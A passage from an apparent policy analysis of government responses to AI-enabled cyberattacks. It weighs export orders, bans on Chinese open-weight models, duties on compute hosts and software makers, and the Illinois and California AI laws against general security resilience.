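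The order may have prevented misuse while the bypass was open, but for 19 days it also denied Fable to foreign defenders, many of them in allied countries, without notice or published criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. In terms of the estimate above, the order raised both *d* and *C* nearly to their maximum. Such an order can be right for a few days in an emergency, but it is a poor permanent policy.

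Woodward and Rogoyski compare these controls with the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Those restrictions failed because people could copy encryption software at almost no cost and its principles were already public. The government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Controls on unpublished models have a better chance of working because training a frontier model is much harder than copying an encryption program. Once a model's weights are public, people can copy them easily too, so controls would probably fail for the same reason.

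### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

A government worried about hidden flaws in Chinese open-weight models, or about depending on a rival's technology, could bar its agencies and contractors from using them. Those concerns are reasonable for sensitive systems, but such a ban would do almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks, because it would bind American companies while criminals could still download the same models. A broad ban could also leave defenders worse off, since Hugging Face needed one of these models to analyse the attack on its network.

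Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers keep open-weight models available in case they lose access to closed ones. They also point out that China could restrict its companies' future releases. Attackers would then have to wait longer for a substitute, which would probably affect preparation time more than any American law would. The restriction would also deprive those countries of their fallback.

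### Duties on hosts and software makers

Governments can also regulate companies that attackers rely on, without having to control the models. For example, they could require companies that rent out powerful computers to verify large customers and respond to reports of abuse. This would affect some attackers who avoid developers' safeguards by running downloaded models. It would not stop those who use stolen accounts, own their hardware or rent from a country without such a rule. Verification also takes up honest customers' time and reduces their privacy, so it would make more sense to require it only for the largest rentals.

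Legal duties on software makers can help regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. Since April 2024, the UK has banned makers of consumer devices from shipping every unit with the same default password. Similar rules for business software would have closed one of the routes a ransomware affiliate used to get into a forestry company. Governments could also require makers to fix serious flaws within a set time and to support old products for longer. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows the limit of this approach, because a legal deadline would not give volunteer maintainers more time to fix them.

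### Whether the laws are too weak, too strict or beside the point

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House of Representatives, compared it to the safety rules that made people trust cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have supported it because they consider it useful, because they already do most of what it requires, or because they want competitors to do the same.

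Some supporters of regulation think California's rules are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a report commissioned by the state's governor, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient". This criticism is persuasive for cyberattacks, because the law requires a developer to publish its assessment of a dangerous model but lets the developer decide whether to release the model. The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to reduce unacceptable risks, though they still set their own criteria for what is acceptable.

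Others worry that rules put law-abiding companies at a disadvantage. If compliance slows a careful developer or makes its product more restrictive, customers may switch to a less careful developer, and the average model in use becomes less safe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitment to pause.

The state laws are probably too light to have this effect. They mostly require documents that large developers already produced, and they exempt smaller companies from the most demanding parts. There is more reason to worry about strict filters, which can push customers towards Chinese models, and about sudden export orders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Peterson Institute article that argues improvised American controls could help China.

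A third group would rather prioritise general resilience. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that basic security failures still account for most successful intrusions. They also argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. California's law partly addresses this concern by covering internal use, but only for catastrophic risks. An intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face could fall below that threshold.

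Unlike the restriction, resilience measures still have a benefit when the substitute has caught up completely, because they don't depend on keeping anyone away from the restricted model. Suppose, in the estimate above, that a programme of faster patching and better logins costs $40 million and prevents 10% of the $1 billion in harm. Its net benefit is $60 million, the same as the restriction's when the substitute has reached 75%.

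The drawback is that replacing a hospital's old systems can take years, while a new model can change attackers' capabilities in a day. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. A restriction on a new model can take effect immediately and expire once substitutes appear. Such a restriction could give the hospital time to replace its systems, provided that somebody pays its staff to do the work.
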